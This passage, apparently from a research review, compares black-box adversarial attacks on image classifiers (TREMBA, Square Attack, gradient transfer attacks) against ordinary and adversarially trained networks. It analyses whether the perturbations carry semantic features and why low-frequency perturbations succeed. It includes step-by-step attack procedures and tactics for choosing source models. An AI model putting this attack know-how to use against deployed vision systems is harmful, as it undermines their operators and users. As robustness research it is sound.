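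The generator is still much faster once trained. It makes a perturbation in one pass, whereas the Logit attack took about three seconds per image on the graphics card that Zhao and colleagues used. This would be a considerable advantage for an attacker who has to test a thousand perturbations on one image, as TREMBA does.

### Whether converged gradient attacks are semantic too

Zhao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that targeted transfer relies on semantic features. They started gradient attacks from random noise and let the perturbations grow without limit. The resulting images showed recognisable parts of the target class. With ResNet-50 as the source model, DenseNet121 classified the Logit attack's images as the target class 84.1% of the time, and VGG16 did so 74.2% of the time. For images made with cross-entropy loss, the rates were 69.3% and 54.1%.

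They also tested whether one perturbation could work on many photographs, by running each attack on a plain grey image and adding the result to 1,000 photographs. On VGG16, the Logit attack's perturbations moved 65.9% of the photographs to the target class on average, while those from cross-entropy moved 20.1%. The Logit perturbations also looked more like the target class. The more recognisable perturbations were again more effective, although this test measured transfer between photographs, not between networks.

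If the small perturbations in the main experiments contain the same features in a fainter form, the Logit attack's success supports the claim. Semantic and noise-like perturbations would then differ mostly in how easily people can see the features. This would fit Menn and colleagues' experiment, in which averaging many noise-like perturbations revealed shapes that people could recognise.

This defence conflicts with Huang and Zhang's argument, which relies on TREMBA's perturbations visibly differing from noise-like ones. If a perturbation that looks like grain also counts as semantic whenever it transfers, we can no longer use the claim that semantic perturbations transfer better to predict which perturbations will transfer. The images made with no limit on perturbation size are also weak evidence about the small perturbations, because the same attack may draw whole objects when it has no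 limit but have to rely on features that need only tiny changes when the limit is tight.

Zhao and colleagues also varied how difficult the target class was to reach. They ranked all the classes by their scores for the original photograph and chose targets from different ranks.

| Rank of the target class | Cross-entropy | Logit attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 89.9% | 83.8% |
| 10th | 76.7% | 81.3% |
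| 200th | 49.7% | 75.0% |
| 500th | 43.1% | 71.0% |
| 1,000th | 25.1% | 52.8% |

Cross-entropy did better when the target was the second-ranked class, which is almost the same as an untargeted attack. The Logit attack did better as the target became less similar to the photograph. Results on Google Cloud Vision were similar. The Logit attack put the target class in the list of labels for 18 of 100 photographs, and cross-entropy did so for 7. Each attack removed the correct label from 51.

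So the loss that produced more recognisable perturbations helped only when the attack had to reach a distant class. This is stronger evidence for the semantic explanation of targeted attacks than anything in Huang and Zhang's results. But the two losses also differ in how well the attack keeps improving over 300 steps, and the results can't separate the two effects.

### Other changes that improve transfer

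*Everywhere Attack* (2025) reviews several explanations for poor targeted transfer, and most of them concern optimisation. Gradients can vanish before the attack is strong enough, the target class's lead over other classes can stop growing, and attackers can take too few steps. None of these depends on whether people can recognise anything in the perturbation.

*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) adjusts the scores during the attack to keep increasing the target class's margin over the other classes. The paper also repeated the Logit attack in almost the same setting and found similar success rates, such as 71.8% from ResNet-50 to DenseNet121. After 300 steps, the original Logit loss had the highest success rate in only one of twelve source-victim pairs. TREMBA's large margin may therefore account for some of its transfer.

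Adjusting a finished perturbation can also make it transfer much better. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) compares methods that do this using the source model's hidden features. For a cross-entropy attack from DenseNet121 to VGG16, two earlier methods raised targeted success from 11.3% to 27.6% and 34.8%, and the paper's own method raised it to 50.3%, all with the same source model. Weaker attacks gained most, which is another reason to distrust comparisons between a new attack and a weak gradient baseline.

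The effect of training across many images is harder to separate from the effect of semantic content, because such training may cause both visible features and better transfer. Park and colleagues found that class shapes become obvious in a perturbation only when it has to work on large groups of images. *Everywhere Attack* mentions the observation that perturbations that work on many images tend to transfer better between networks.

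*Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) applies this idea without extra images. At each step, the attack runs the source model on both the whole perturbed image and a region of it, and adjusts the perturbation to make the features of the two more similar. With ResNet-50 as the source model, this raised average targeted success by six percentage points over an earlier attack called ODI. The gain was smaller when the attack used the Logit loss on its own. The paper's explanation is that the Logit loss can grow without limit while the similarity score can't, so the Logit loss ends up having more influence on the attack.

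The scales and feathers in TREMBA's perturbations might therefore result from training on many photographs without causing the better transfer. An experiment could test this by varying the number of training photographs and measuring both how recognisable the patterns are and how well the perturbations transfer.

### Source models with a little robustness

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, kept the attack the same and changed only the source model. They used several versions of ResNet-50, one with ordinary training and the others trained on adversarial images to resist perturbations up to Euclidean length r.

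Robust source models provide a useful test because they tend to have gradients that people can interpret. Adversarial training discourages a network from using non-robust features, so it has to rely more on features that survive a perturbation. If recognisable features transfer better, perturbations made on a more robust source model should transfer better.

Springer and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with a different target class. They ran the Logit attack for 300 steps with a budget of 16 out of 255. The table gives the targeted success rate on some of the victim models.

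| Training limit r | VGG16 | DenseNet121 | Inception-v3 | EfficientNet-B4 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 40.0% | 77.9% | 43.6% | 39.6% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 78.8% | 84.0% | 73.1% | 68.9% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 62.4% | 67.0% | 55.0% | 53.6% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

The first four victims are convolutional networks, like the source, while ViT and CLIP are transformers. Raising r from 0 to 0.1 improved transfer to all six victims and nearly doubled it on VGG16. An r of 0.1 is a very small amount of robustness. On a 224×224 image, the attack's own budget allows a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 24, more than 200 times as large.

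Changing the source model mattered more than changing the loss. Cross-entropy with the slightly robust source did better than the Logit attack with the ordinary source on all ten victim models in the full comparison. The method also improved untargeted attacks.

However, transfer to convolutional networks fell again when r rose from 0.1 to 1, and kept falling at larger values. If perturbations keep becoming more recognisable as the source becomes more robust, the most recognisable ones do not transfer best. Springer and colleagues suggest that a very robust source does not use many of the easily changed features that ordinary victims use, so attacks on it do not change those features. The best source seems to share both robust and easily changed features with its victims.

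The absolute figures depend on details that are easy to overlook. The success rate from an ordinary ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 is 43.6% in the table, but Zhao and colleagues measured 9.4% for nominally the same attack and budget. Comparisons between rows of the table are therefore much more reliable than comparisons between papers.

Springer and colleagues also tested whether hidden features transfer as well as labels do. They perturbed 990 photographs so that the source model's activations just before its final layer matched those of ten other photographs, the targets. They then gave the perturbed photographs to each victim model and measured the cosine similarity between its activations for each one and for its target.

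On VGG16, the similarity was 0.333 with an ordinary source, 0.528 at r = 0.1, and 0.333 again at r = 5. On ViT, it rose from 0.066 to a peak of 0.206. The changes are more informative than the absolute values because unrelated photographs can produce fairly similar activations.

Springer and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks may share few features, even when a targeted attack transfers between them. The attack may succeed by changing a few very vulnerable features. This is a problem for Huang and Zhang's explanation, because TREMBA used only source models with ordinary training to attack ordinary victims. Two networks can give an attacked image the same label without recognising scales in the same way. An ensemble of four networks should favour features they share, but those features could still be invisible to people.

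### CLIP as a victim and as a guide

CLIP is a harder test because it was trained to match images with text descriptions instead of ImageNet classes. It classifies a photograph by choosing the class name whose text encoding is closest to the image's. In the experiment by Springer and colleagues, perturbations from an ordinary ResNet-50 almost never made CLIP predict the target class, while perturbations from a source with r = 1 succeeded on 26.7% of photographs.

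The best value of r was therefore higher for CLIP than for the convolutional networks. It was also higher for ViT, but only slightly. Robust features seem to be more useful the more a victim differs from the source in design and training. If these are also the features people recognise most easily, semantic content may matter for victims that differ greatly from the source and much less for similar ones. TREMBA's ImageNet experiments used only convolutional networks, so they could not show this pattern.

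Even so, the experiment varied the source's robustness rather than the meaning of the perturbation. The similarity between CLIP's activations rose only from 0.529 to 0.613 as r increased from 0 to 1, much less than one might expect from the increase in targeted success. A small change in the features could change which of 1,000 class names is closest.

Attackers can also use CLIP to guide the training of a generator. Jeong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Black-Box Generative Attacks via Generator Semantic Consistency*, compared several untargeted generator-based attacks on photographs of birds, cars and aircraft, which the generators had not seen in training. The victim models' average accuracy was 90.9% before the attacks. PDCL, which uses text prompts and CLIP, lowered it to 43.9%, and GAMA, which is also guided by CLIP, lowered it to 48.6%. FACL, which works with image frequencies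 and doesn't use CLIP, lowered it to 44.1%.

Guidance from CLIP, a model that connects images with words, thus gave almost no advantage over a frequency-based attack. The attacks differ in other ways, so CLIP may have helped PDCL by more than the small gap between them. But the result is similar to that of the diffusion experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which guidance towards another class did little by itself.

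### Untargeted attacks on textures

The case for class features is much weaker in untargeted attacks. Nakka and Salzmann (2021), in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, trained generators without using any class labels or scores. They took a layer f from the middle of the source model and maximised

‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖²,

where x is the original photograph and x̂ is the perturbed one after clipping to the budget. The generator only has to change that layer's features as much as possible, in any direction.

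Nakka and Salzmann chose a middle layer because the middle layers of a convolutional network respond to textures, and they found that these textures look similar across networks. Layers near the input respond to colours and edges, and changing these responses enough takes a large perturbation. Layers near the output respond to whole objects, in ways that are specific to one network and its task.

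The paper compares its middle-layer attack with two earlier generators, GAP and CDA, whose losses depend on the source model's class predictions. All three used the same generator architectures, the same 1.2 million ImageNet photographs and the same perturbation limit of 10 out of 255. On networks other than the source, GAP changed the predicted label for 73.5% of photographs on average, CDA for 76.5%, and the middle-layer attack for 86.8%. Since only the loss differed, this is closer to a controlled experiment than the comparison between TREMBA and Trans-NES.

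The resulting perturbations contain repeating patterns that match the middle-layer filters they disturb most. They are clearly structured but don't depict a class. Nakka and Salzmann also report that attacking the layers that represent objects works well on the source model but transfers poorly. If transfer depended on high-level semantic features, one would expect almost the opposite.

The generator can be trained on images that don't show the classes it attacks, though the choice of images affects how well it works. When Nakka and Salzmann trained it on 40,000 comic images, still using ImageNet networks as source models, it changed the labels of 88.6% of ImageNet photographs on average, excluding attacks on the source model itself. When they trained it on chest X-rays, the figure was 56.7%.

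In a more extreme test, the source model was a network trained to diagnose chest X-rays. A generator trained on comics against this network changed the labels of 70.3% of ImageNet photographs. If the X-ray network began from ImageNet weights, as such networks often do, it may have kept general texture filters from that earlier training, but its classes were still unrelated to ImageNet's.

The perturbations also transferred to object detection. With a budget of 16, a generator trained on comics against ImageNet classifiers lowered the average precision of four detectors from 62.7 to 10.0 out of 100, while GAP and CDA lowered it to 22.2 and 21.1. A detector has to locate objects as well as label them, so an attack on shared texture features can impair it without producing any particular label.

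These findings make it more likely that TREMBA's scales and feathers work partly as textures, by disturbing middle-layer filters that many networks share. Attacks on targets with a distinctive shape but little texture, such as "wine bottle" or "bicycle", would help separate this effect from the effect of class features.

### Preserving the outline of the original object

Jeong and colleagues use "semantic" in a different sense. They want the generator to track the object already in the photograph so that the perturbation falls on and around it. Their attack is untargeted, and nothing in it adds features of another class.

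Their generator has six blocks in the middle. They noticed that the early blocks preserve the object's outline and the later ones blur it. To measure this, they clustered each block's features into foreground and background, compared the foreground with the object's true outline, and calculated how much the overlap varied between blocks. Low variation means the outline stays about equally clear throughout the generator.

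To keep the outline stable, they train two copies of the generator. The student learns in the usual way. After each step, the teacher's weights θ′ move slightly towards the student's weights θ:

θ′ ← 0.999·θ′ + 0.001·θ.

The teacher changes slowly and averages out many of the student's temporary fluctuations. A penalty applies whenever the student's features in the first two blocks differ too much from the teacher's. This penalty applies only during training, so it doesn't slow the attack.

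Jeong and colleagues added this method to six existing attacks and tested them on 21 victim models. The attacks were CDA, GAMA, FACL, PDCL, Nakka and Salzmann's middle-layer attack (LTP), and BIA, a related attack on middle-layer features. In the table, a larger fall in accuracy means that adding the method made the attack stronger.

| Attack | Variation in the outline, before → after | Further fall in victims' accuracy |
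|---|---|---|
| CDA | 2.77 → 1.51 | 6.89 points |
| LTP | 2.59 → 2.98 | 6.34 points |
| BIA | 2.82 → 2.06 | 1.04 points |
| GAMA | 2.46 → 1.41 | 1.12 points |
| FACL | 2.19 → 1.17 | 1.07 points |
| PDCL | 2.08 → 0.71 | 0.07 points |

The addition helped every attack, but the size of the gain didn't match the change in the outline's stability. LTP had the second-largest gain even though its outline became less stable. PDCL gained almost nothing, even though its outline's stability improved the most. Jeong and colleagues suggest that PDCL already gets a similar benefit from CLIP, which could explain its small gain but not LTP's large one.

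Changes in smoothness may explain some of the results. In five of the six attacks, the addition increased the share of low frequencies in the generator's last blocks. In CDA, for example, the share rose from 77% to 96%. LTP again differed from the others, with its share falling from 95% to 75%. Jeong and colleagues think this restored useful fine detail. The addition may therefore work by correcting an imbalance between coarse and fine patterns, whichever is in excess.

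The gains also depended on the victim. With CDA, the addition lowered the accuracy of all eleven convolutional networks by 5 to 36 points, but changed the accuracy of the ten other victims by less than one point. If the attack had become better at disturbing object features that all networks share, the transformers' accuracy should have fallen too. With LTP, however, accuracy fell on all 21 victims.

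The best evidence for their explanation comes from changing where the penalty applies. With BIA, the victims' average accuracy was 45.2% without the addition and 44.1% with the penalty on the early blocks. With the penalty on either the middle or the late blocks, it was 45.8%, slightly worse for the attacker than no addition. The early blocks seem to matter, but this supports preserving the structure of the original photograph, not drawing features of a target class as TREMBA does.

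### Separating recognisable content from its usual companions

None of these experiments varies only how recognisable a perturbation is. Changing the source model also changes which invisible features the attack uses. Changing the loss also changes how far the target class scores above the others, and a generator trained on many images differs from a gradient attack in nearly every respect.

One could scramble the perturbation by keeping the strength of every frequency but shifting the waves at random. This would leave it equally smooth and destroy any scales or feathers, but it would also destroy features that networks respond to and people can't see. If the scrambled version transferred badly, the loss of recognisable content might not be the reason.

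A better test would make many perturbations for each photograph with the same source models, budget and loss, and keep only those that give the target class nearly the same lead on those models. People who don't know the target class would then try to pick it from a list by looking at each perturbation. If recognisability has its own effect, the perturbations they identify most often should also transfer most often to other networks. The test would include both generators and gradient attacks and check for the correlation within each, because a correlation that appears only when the two are mixed could come from some other difference between them.

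Gradient attacks would be strong competitors in such a test. BASES and GFCS often succeeded within a few queries by relying mainly on gradients from source models, without using a generator or trying to produce recognisable features. However, their budgets and source models differed from TREMBA's.

A simpler experiment on TREMBA would start Huang and Zhang's pixel search from a 300-step Logit perturbation, made on the same four source models with random resizing at each step. Comparing the share of photographs on which this perturbation succeeds at the first query with the share for TREMBA's first perturbation would measure transfer without the later search. If the two shares were similar, the remaining difference in queries would have to come from searching the embedding.

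## Attacks on adversarially trained models

Adversarial training is the standard defence against small perturbations. At every training step, an attack perturbs the current batch of images, and the network learns to classify the perturbed images correctly. Adversarially trained models are a hard test for TREMBA, because its decoder learns to produce patterns that fool its source models. If adversarial training has made a victim robust to those patterns, searching among them should achieve little.

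### TREMBA and AutoZOOM on defended networks

Huang and Zhang ran untargeted attacks on two defended networks, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet, again with ε = 0.03125 and up to 50,000 queries per image. In both cases, TREMBA's source model was also adversarially trained. For CIFAR-10, they used a public defended network as the source and trained a victim with a different architecture by the same method. For ImageNet, they used two networks from *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018).

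Xie and colleagues noticed that a faint perturbation can cause large spurious responses in a network's inner layers. They added blocks that average each response with others across the image, which suppresses much of this noise. They also trained the networks on images perturbed by up to 16 steps on the pixel scale. The defence lowered ResNet-152's accuracy on unaltered photographs from 79.1% with ordinary training to 65.3%.

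The table gives the success rates and estimates of the queries per success, with the penalty for failures removed as before.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 success | Queries per success | ImageNet success | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREMBA | 42.7% | 2,500 | 49.6% | 5,300 |
| TREMBA_OSP | 41.6% | 3,700 | 50.4% | 4,800 |
| AutoZOOM | 33.7% | 5,500 | 38.8% | 4,000 |
| Trans-NES | 32.9% | 12,000 | 32.8% | 4,600 |
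| NES | 32.2% | 16,200 | 29.7% | 10,200 |

TREMBA fooled the most images on both datasets. Huang and Zhang also report that it more than halved the average number of queries on ImageNet, but their average includes the penalty for failures. When AutoZOOM succeeded on ImageNet, it used slightly fewer queries than TREMBA, probably because it fooled only the easier images. On CIFAR-10, TREMBA's reduction in queries remains large without the penalty.

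More surprisingly, AutoZOOM did worse than NES on ordinary ImageNet networks, but its success rate on the defended network was nine percentage points higher. It also beat Trans-NES, even though Trans-NES used a defended source model. Huang and Zhang suspect that AutoZOOM produces low-frequency perturbations and that these work better against defended networks than ordinary ones, but they did not measure the frequencies.

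### Low-frequency weaknesses

*On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* tests this hypothesis well because it tried attacks limited to part of the frequency range on both ordinary and defended networks. One version kept only the lowest 128 × 128 frequencies out of 299 × 299, or about 18%.

This low-frequency version always did better than versions with equally many middle, high or random frequencies, so the benefit did not come simply from searching a smaller space. But it beat the unrestricted attack only against defended models. Low-frequency perturbations transferred no better than unrestricted ones between ordinary networks, and they did worse when the attacker had full access to an ordinary network. Shrinking the perturbation and enlarging it again by bilinear interpolation gave similar results, and AutoZOOM's simpler decoder uses the same kind of enlargement. This pattern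 matches AutoZOOM's reversal well.

The CIFAR-10 results are also consistent with the low-frequency explanation. With full access to a defended network, the attack succeeded on 54.6% of images when it could use all 32 × 32 frequencies, but on only 37.0% when it could use the lowest 8 × 8, the size of AutoZOOM's grid for these images. Restricting the search to low frequencies should therefore help little on CIFAR-10, where AutoZOOM led NES by only 1.5 points.

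One reason for caution is that the ImageNet defences in these experiments were much weaker than the one TREMBA faced. They included the winner of a 2017 competition. When Xie and colleagues tested that defence against the competition's five best attacks, it classified only 0.04% of images correctly under all five. Their own ResNet-152 classified 46.4% correctly in the same test.

Other evidence suggests that the weakness is more general. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) added waves of a single frequency to CIFAR-10 images. Adversarial training made the network much less sensitive to most frequencies but slightly more sensitive to the lowest ones. When random noise was limited to the lowest frequencies, the adversarially trained network made more than twice as many errors as the ordinary one. Perturbations computed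 against the adversarially trained network were also mostly low-frequency, while those for the ordinary network were spread evenly across the spectrum.

*Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) reports a similar difference on ImageNet. Adversarially trained networks were most sensitive to low frequencies, and ordinary ones to medium and high frequencies. The perturbations closely followed the frequencies to which each network was sensitive.

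A decoder trained on a defended source should therefore learn to produce smoother perturbations, which may account for some of TREMBA's success in Huang and Zhang's test. Smoothness may also affect how meaningful a perturbation looks. Yin and colleagues point out that one method for visualising a network's features produces recognisable images by working in low frequencies, and they suggest that the gradients of adversarially trained networks look meaningful for a similar reason. If so, low frequencies could produce both the recognisable shapes and the success against defended networks, without one causing the other.

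Frequency does not explain everything, however. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same frequency profile as fog, its accuracy on images with the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%.

Low-frequency perturbations also help against defences that clean up an image before classifying it. Guo and colleagues tested a label-only attack on several such defences. The version using random pixel noise consistently failed to find an inconspicuous perturbation, while the low-frequency version usually succeeded. They had expected this because denoising usually leaves low frequencies intact.

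### How Square Attack works

Square Attack provides a useful comparison with TREMBA because it has no source model and its perturbations contain no deliberate features of any class. The ℓ∞ version by Andriushchenko and colleagues works as follows:

1. The attacker covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each stripe's three colour values up or down by ε at random.
2. The attacker picks a random square and chooses a direction, up or down, for each colour. Every pixel in the square then moves to ε above or below its original value in that colour.
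3. The attacker queries the victim and keeps the change if it reduces the correct class's lead over the other classes.
4. The attacker repeats the last two steps with smaller and smaller squares until the label changes or the queries run out.

A square completely covers more filter positions than other shapes of the same size. An s × s filter fits completely inside an a × b rectangle in (a − s + 1)(b − s + 1) positions. With 36 changed pixels and a 3 × 3 filter, a 6 × 6 square covers 16 positions, a 4 × 9 rectangle covers 14, and a 2 × 18 strip covers none. Moving every pixel of a colour in the same direction also helps the attack. On an ordinary ResNet-50, choosing the direction separately for each pixel raised the average number of queries from 73 to 153.

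A defence can make a network's gradients misleading without removing the perturbations that fool it, a problem called gradient masking. Square Attack is much less affected by this because it doesn't estimate gradients. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested an MNIST network adversarially trained with an ℓ∞ limit, but attacked it with perturbations of Euclidean length up to 2. A gradient attack with full access to the network and 100 random restarts reduced its accuracy to 59.8%, while Square Attack reduced it to 16.7% with only 10,000 queries.

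### TREMBA with ordinary source models

Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, tested TREMBA, Square Attack and twelve other black-box attacks on a range of defended ImageNet networks. They used 5,000 photographs, untargeted attacks and a perturbation budget of 4/255, about half of what Huang and Zhang used. TREMBA kept its four original source models, all trained in the ordinary way, and was allowed about 4,000 queries per image, compared with 1,000 for Square Attack.

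TREMBA succeeded on 89.6% of images against an ordinary ResNet-50, but on 3.6% against an adversarially trained one. The table gives the success rates on five defended networks. AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks with full access to the victim, so its figures show roughly how many images an attacker could hope to fool.

| Defended victim | AutoAttack | Square Attack | TREMBA | BASES |
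|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.5% | 20.6% | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.8% | 16.1% | 3.6% | 2.8% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.9% | 15.1% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 26.0% | 8.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Swin-L | 26.0% | 8.7% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

The last two are much larger networks, and their training also included extensive pretraining and varied alterations to the images. Swin-L is a transformer, and the others are convolutional networks.

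Square Attack did far better than TREMBA on every defended network, with a quarter as many queries. Its success rate was 33% to 41% of AutoAttack's, while TREMBA's was 5% to 8%. TREMBA's low rates therefore can't be explained just by a shortage of images on which an attack could succeed.

Square Attack's success rate on the strongest networks fell roughly in line with AutoAttack's, so it may do worse there simply because fewer images can be fooled at all. Djilani and colleagues suggest that attacks like Square do worse because the victim's decision boundary differs from the source model's, but Square Attack has no source model.

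Square Attack's results are also consistent with adversarially trained models being weak against low-frequency perturbations. With the settings that Djilani and colleagues list, its squares start about 200 pixels wide on a 224×224 image and are still about 50 pixels wide after 100 queries. Large patches of uniform colour contain mostly low frequencies, but the attack's stripes and sharp edges add high frequencies, and the experiment did not separate the effects of the two.

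### Matching the source to the victim

Djilani and colleagues then replaced the ordinary source models with adversarially trained ones. TREMBA and BASES each used two, a WideResNet-101-2 and a Swin-B. The table also includes MI-FGSM, a gradient attack with momentum that uses one source model and no queries. Each cell gives the success rate with ordinary source models, then with adversarially trained ones.

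| Victim | TREMBA | BASES | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 89.6% → 67.5% | 81.1% → 17.9% | 51.6% → 16.0% |
| Defended ResNet-18 | 4.1% → 10.6% | 2.4% → 12.0% | 1.0% → 12.4% |
| Defended ConvNeXt-L | 1.5% → 4.9% | 1.2% → 12.0% | 0.6% → 9.7% |
| Defended Swin-L | 1.3% → 4.4% | 1.3% → 12.6% | 0.5% → 8.9% |

Using defended source models made attacks more successful against defended victims but less successful against the ordinary one. The MI-FGSM results are the clearest evidence because the two source models had the same architecture and differed mainly in their training, whereas for TREMBA and BASES the number and design of the source models also changed.

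TREMBA lost much less than BASES on the ordinary ResNet-50, perhaps because its longer search could make up for a poor start, but it also gained less on the defended networks. With defended sources, MI-FGSM fooled more images than TREMBA on all three of these networks and used no queries. TREMBA's generator had trained at a perturbation budget of 8/255, twice that of the attack, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Djilani and colleagues did not report results for TREMBA_OSP, the variant designed for defended networks.

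An attack called LGV provides an accidental test of how much it matters to match the source model to the target. LGV continues training its source at a high learning rate and saves copies of it. When Djilani and colleagues started from a defended source, this extra training destroyed the defence, and the copies had no accuracy left under AutoAttack. LGV then performed as if its source were undefended, fooling the ordinary ResNet-50 on 81.3% of images but the defended Swin-L on only 1.6%.

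Another of the victim models combined a defended network with an ordinary one. AutoAttack succeeded against it slightly less often than against Swin-L alone. With ordinary source models, however, TREMBA succeeded on 2.9% of images and BASES on 4.8%, well above their rates on Swin-L. The ordinary network seems to have reintroduced some of the weaknesses that ordinary source models share.

Matching may help because defended networks have similar gradients. Over 1,000 images, the gradients of defended victims were closer in direction to those of defended sources than to those of ordinary sources, even when the architectures were very different. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* also shows that matching helps on CIFAR-10, where perturbations from another defended network succeeded against a defended victim on 38.1% of images and those from an ordinary network on 14.4%. The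 victim already misclassified 12.9% of unaltered images, so the perturbations from the ordinary network may have caused almost no additional errors.

The losses on the ordinary ResNet-50 are consistent with the results of Springer and colleagues on slightly robust source models, since the defended sources here were far more robust.

### Larger budgets and more queries

Raising the perturbation budget helped TREMBA more than most of the other attacks. The table gives its success rates with ordinary source models.

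| Budget | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Defended ResNet-50 | Defended Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 89.6% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| 8/255 | 99.5% | 9.5% | 4.0% |
| 16/255 | 99.8% | 32.7% | 16.4% |

At 16/255, BASES succeeded on only 13.8% of images on the defended ResNet-50, and none of the pure transfer attacks did much better. Square Attack remained effective at this budget, but its exact success rate is unclear. Djilani and colleagues report 79% when discussing the larger budget, but elsewhere they give the same figure for an undefended network.

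More queries had a smaller effect. At 4/255, quadrupling TREMBA's query budget raised its success on the defended ResNet-50 from 3.6% to 5.2%. At 16/255, doubling the budget raised it from 32.7% to 37.8%. Djilani and colleagues call the effect of extra queries negligible, which is fair for BASES, whose success rose by only 0.3 points, but TREMBA was still slowly finding new successes.

### Why the two studies differ

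TREMBA succeeded on 49.6% of images in Huang and Zhang's ImageNet test but on only 3.6% in the test on the defended ResNet-50. Differences in attack conditions probably explain most of this gap. Increasing the perturbation budget from 4/255 to 8/255, which is close to Huang and Zhang's budget, raises the success rate from 3.6% to 9.5%. Using defended source models multiplied TREMBA's success rate on the defended ResNet-18 by 2.6, and allowing four times as many queries multiplied it by about 1.5 on the ResNet-50. If these three effects multiplied together, TREMBA would succeed on about 37% of images. The effects may not combine this way, but the estimate shows that the two results are compatible.

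Huang and Zhang's source and victim were also unusually alike, since both came from the same research group and used the same kind of denoising blocks. The strength of the defences is harder to compare. Xie and colleagues trained their networks against larger perturbations, but only from targeted attacks, and they also used targeted attacks to measure robustness to an attacker with full access to the network. An untargeted attack only has to reach the easiest wrong class, so those measurements probably overstate how well the networks resist TREMBA. On the defended ResNet-50 at 4/255, even AutoAttack succeeded on only 43.8% of images, so a black-box attack could hardly have reached 49.6%.

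### What the embedding inherits

TREMBA's decoder stays fixed during the search, so its perturbations still target the weaknesses of its source models. If the victim does not share those weaknesses, the search can only choose among patterns that mostly don't work. Square Attack avoids this problem because it learns nothing from a source model. As a result, it needs more queries on ordinary networks but is much more effective than TREMBA on defended ones.

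At 4/255, TREMBA's perturbations kept very little of their effect on defended networks, which is also a problem for the idea that its patterns are features that networks in general use to recognise objects. Defended networks seem to rely more on features that people can recognise, so one might expect perturbations that work mainly through such features to keep more of their effect.

The evidence is inconclusive, because a defended network resists small changes to any feature, recognisable or not. TREMBA's better results at 16/255 could mean that its patterns, when strong enough, do affect defended networks. But TREMBA also had thousands of queries, while the transfer attacks had none. Comparing only TREMBA's first perturbation with those from the transfer attacks would show how much of its lead came from the patterns.

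An attacker who doesn't know whether the victim has a defence will find it hard to choose source models. With defended sources, TREMBA did 22 points worse on the ordinary ResNet-50 and 2 to 7 points better on the defended victims. A gradient attack can switch source models immediately, whereas TREMBA must first train a new generator. An attacker could train one generator on ordinary networks and another on defended ones, then use the first few queries to choose between them. Neither Huang and Zhang nor Djilani and colleagues report trying this, or training a single generator on both kinds of network.
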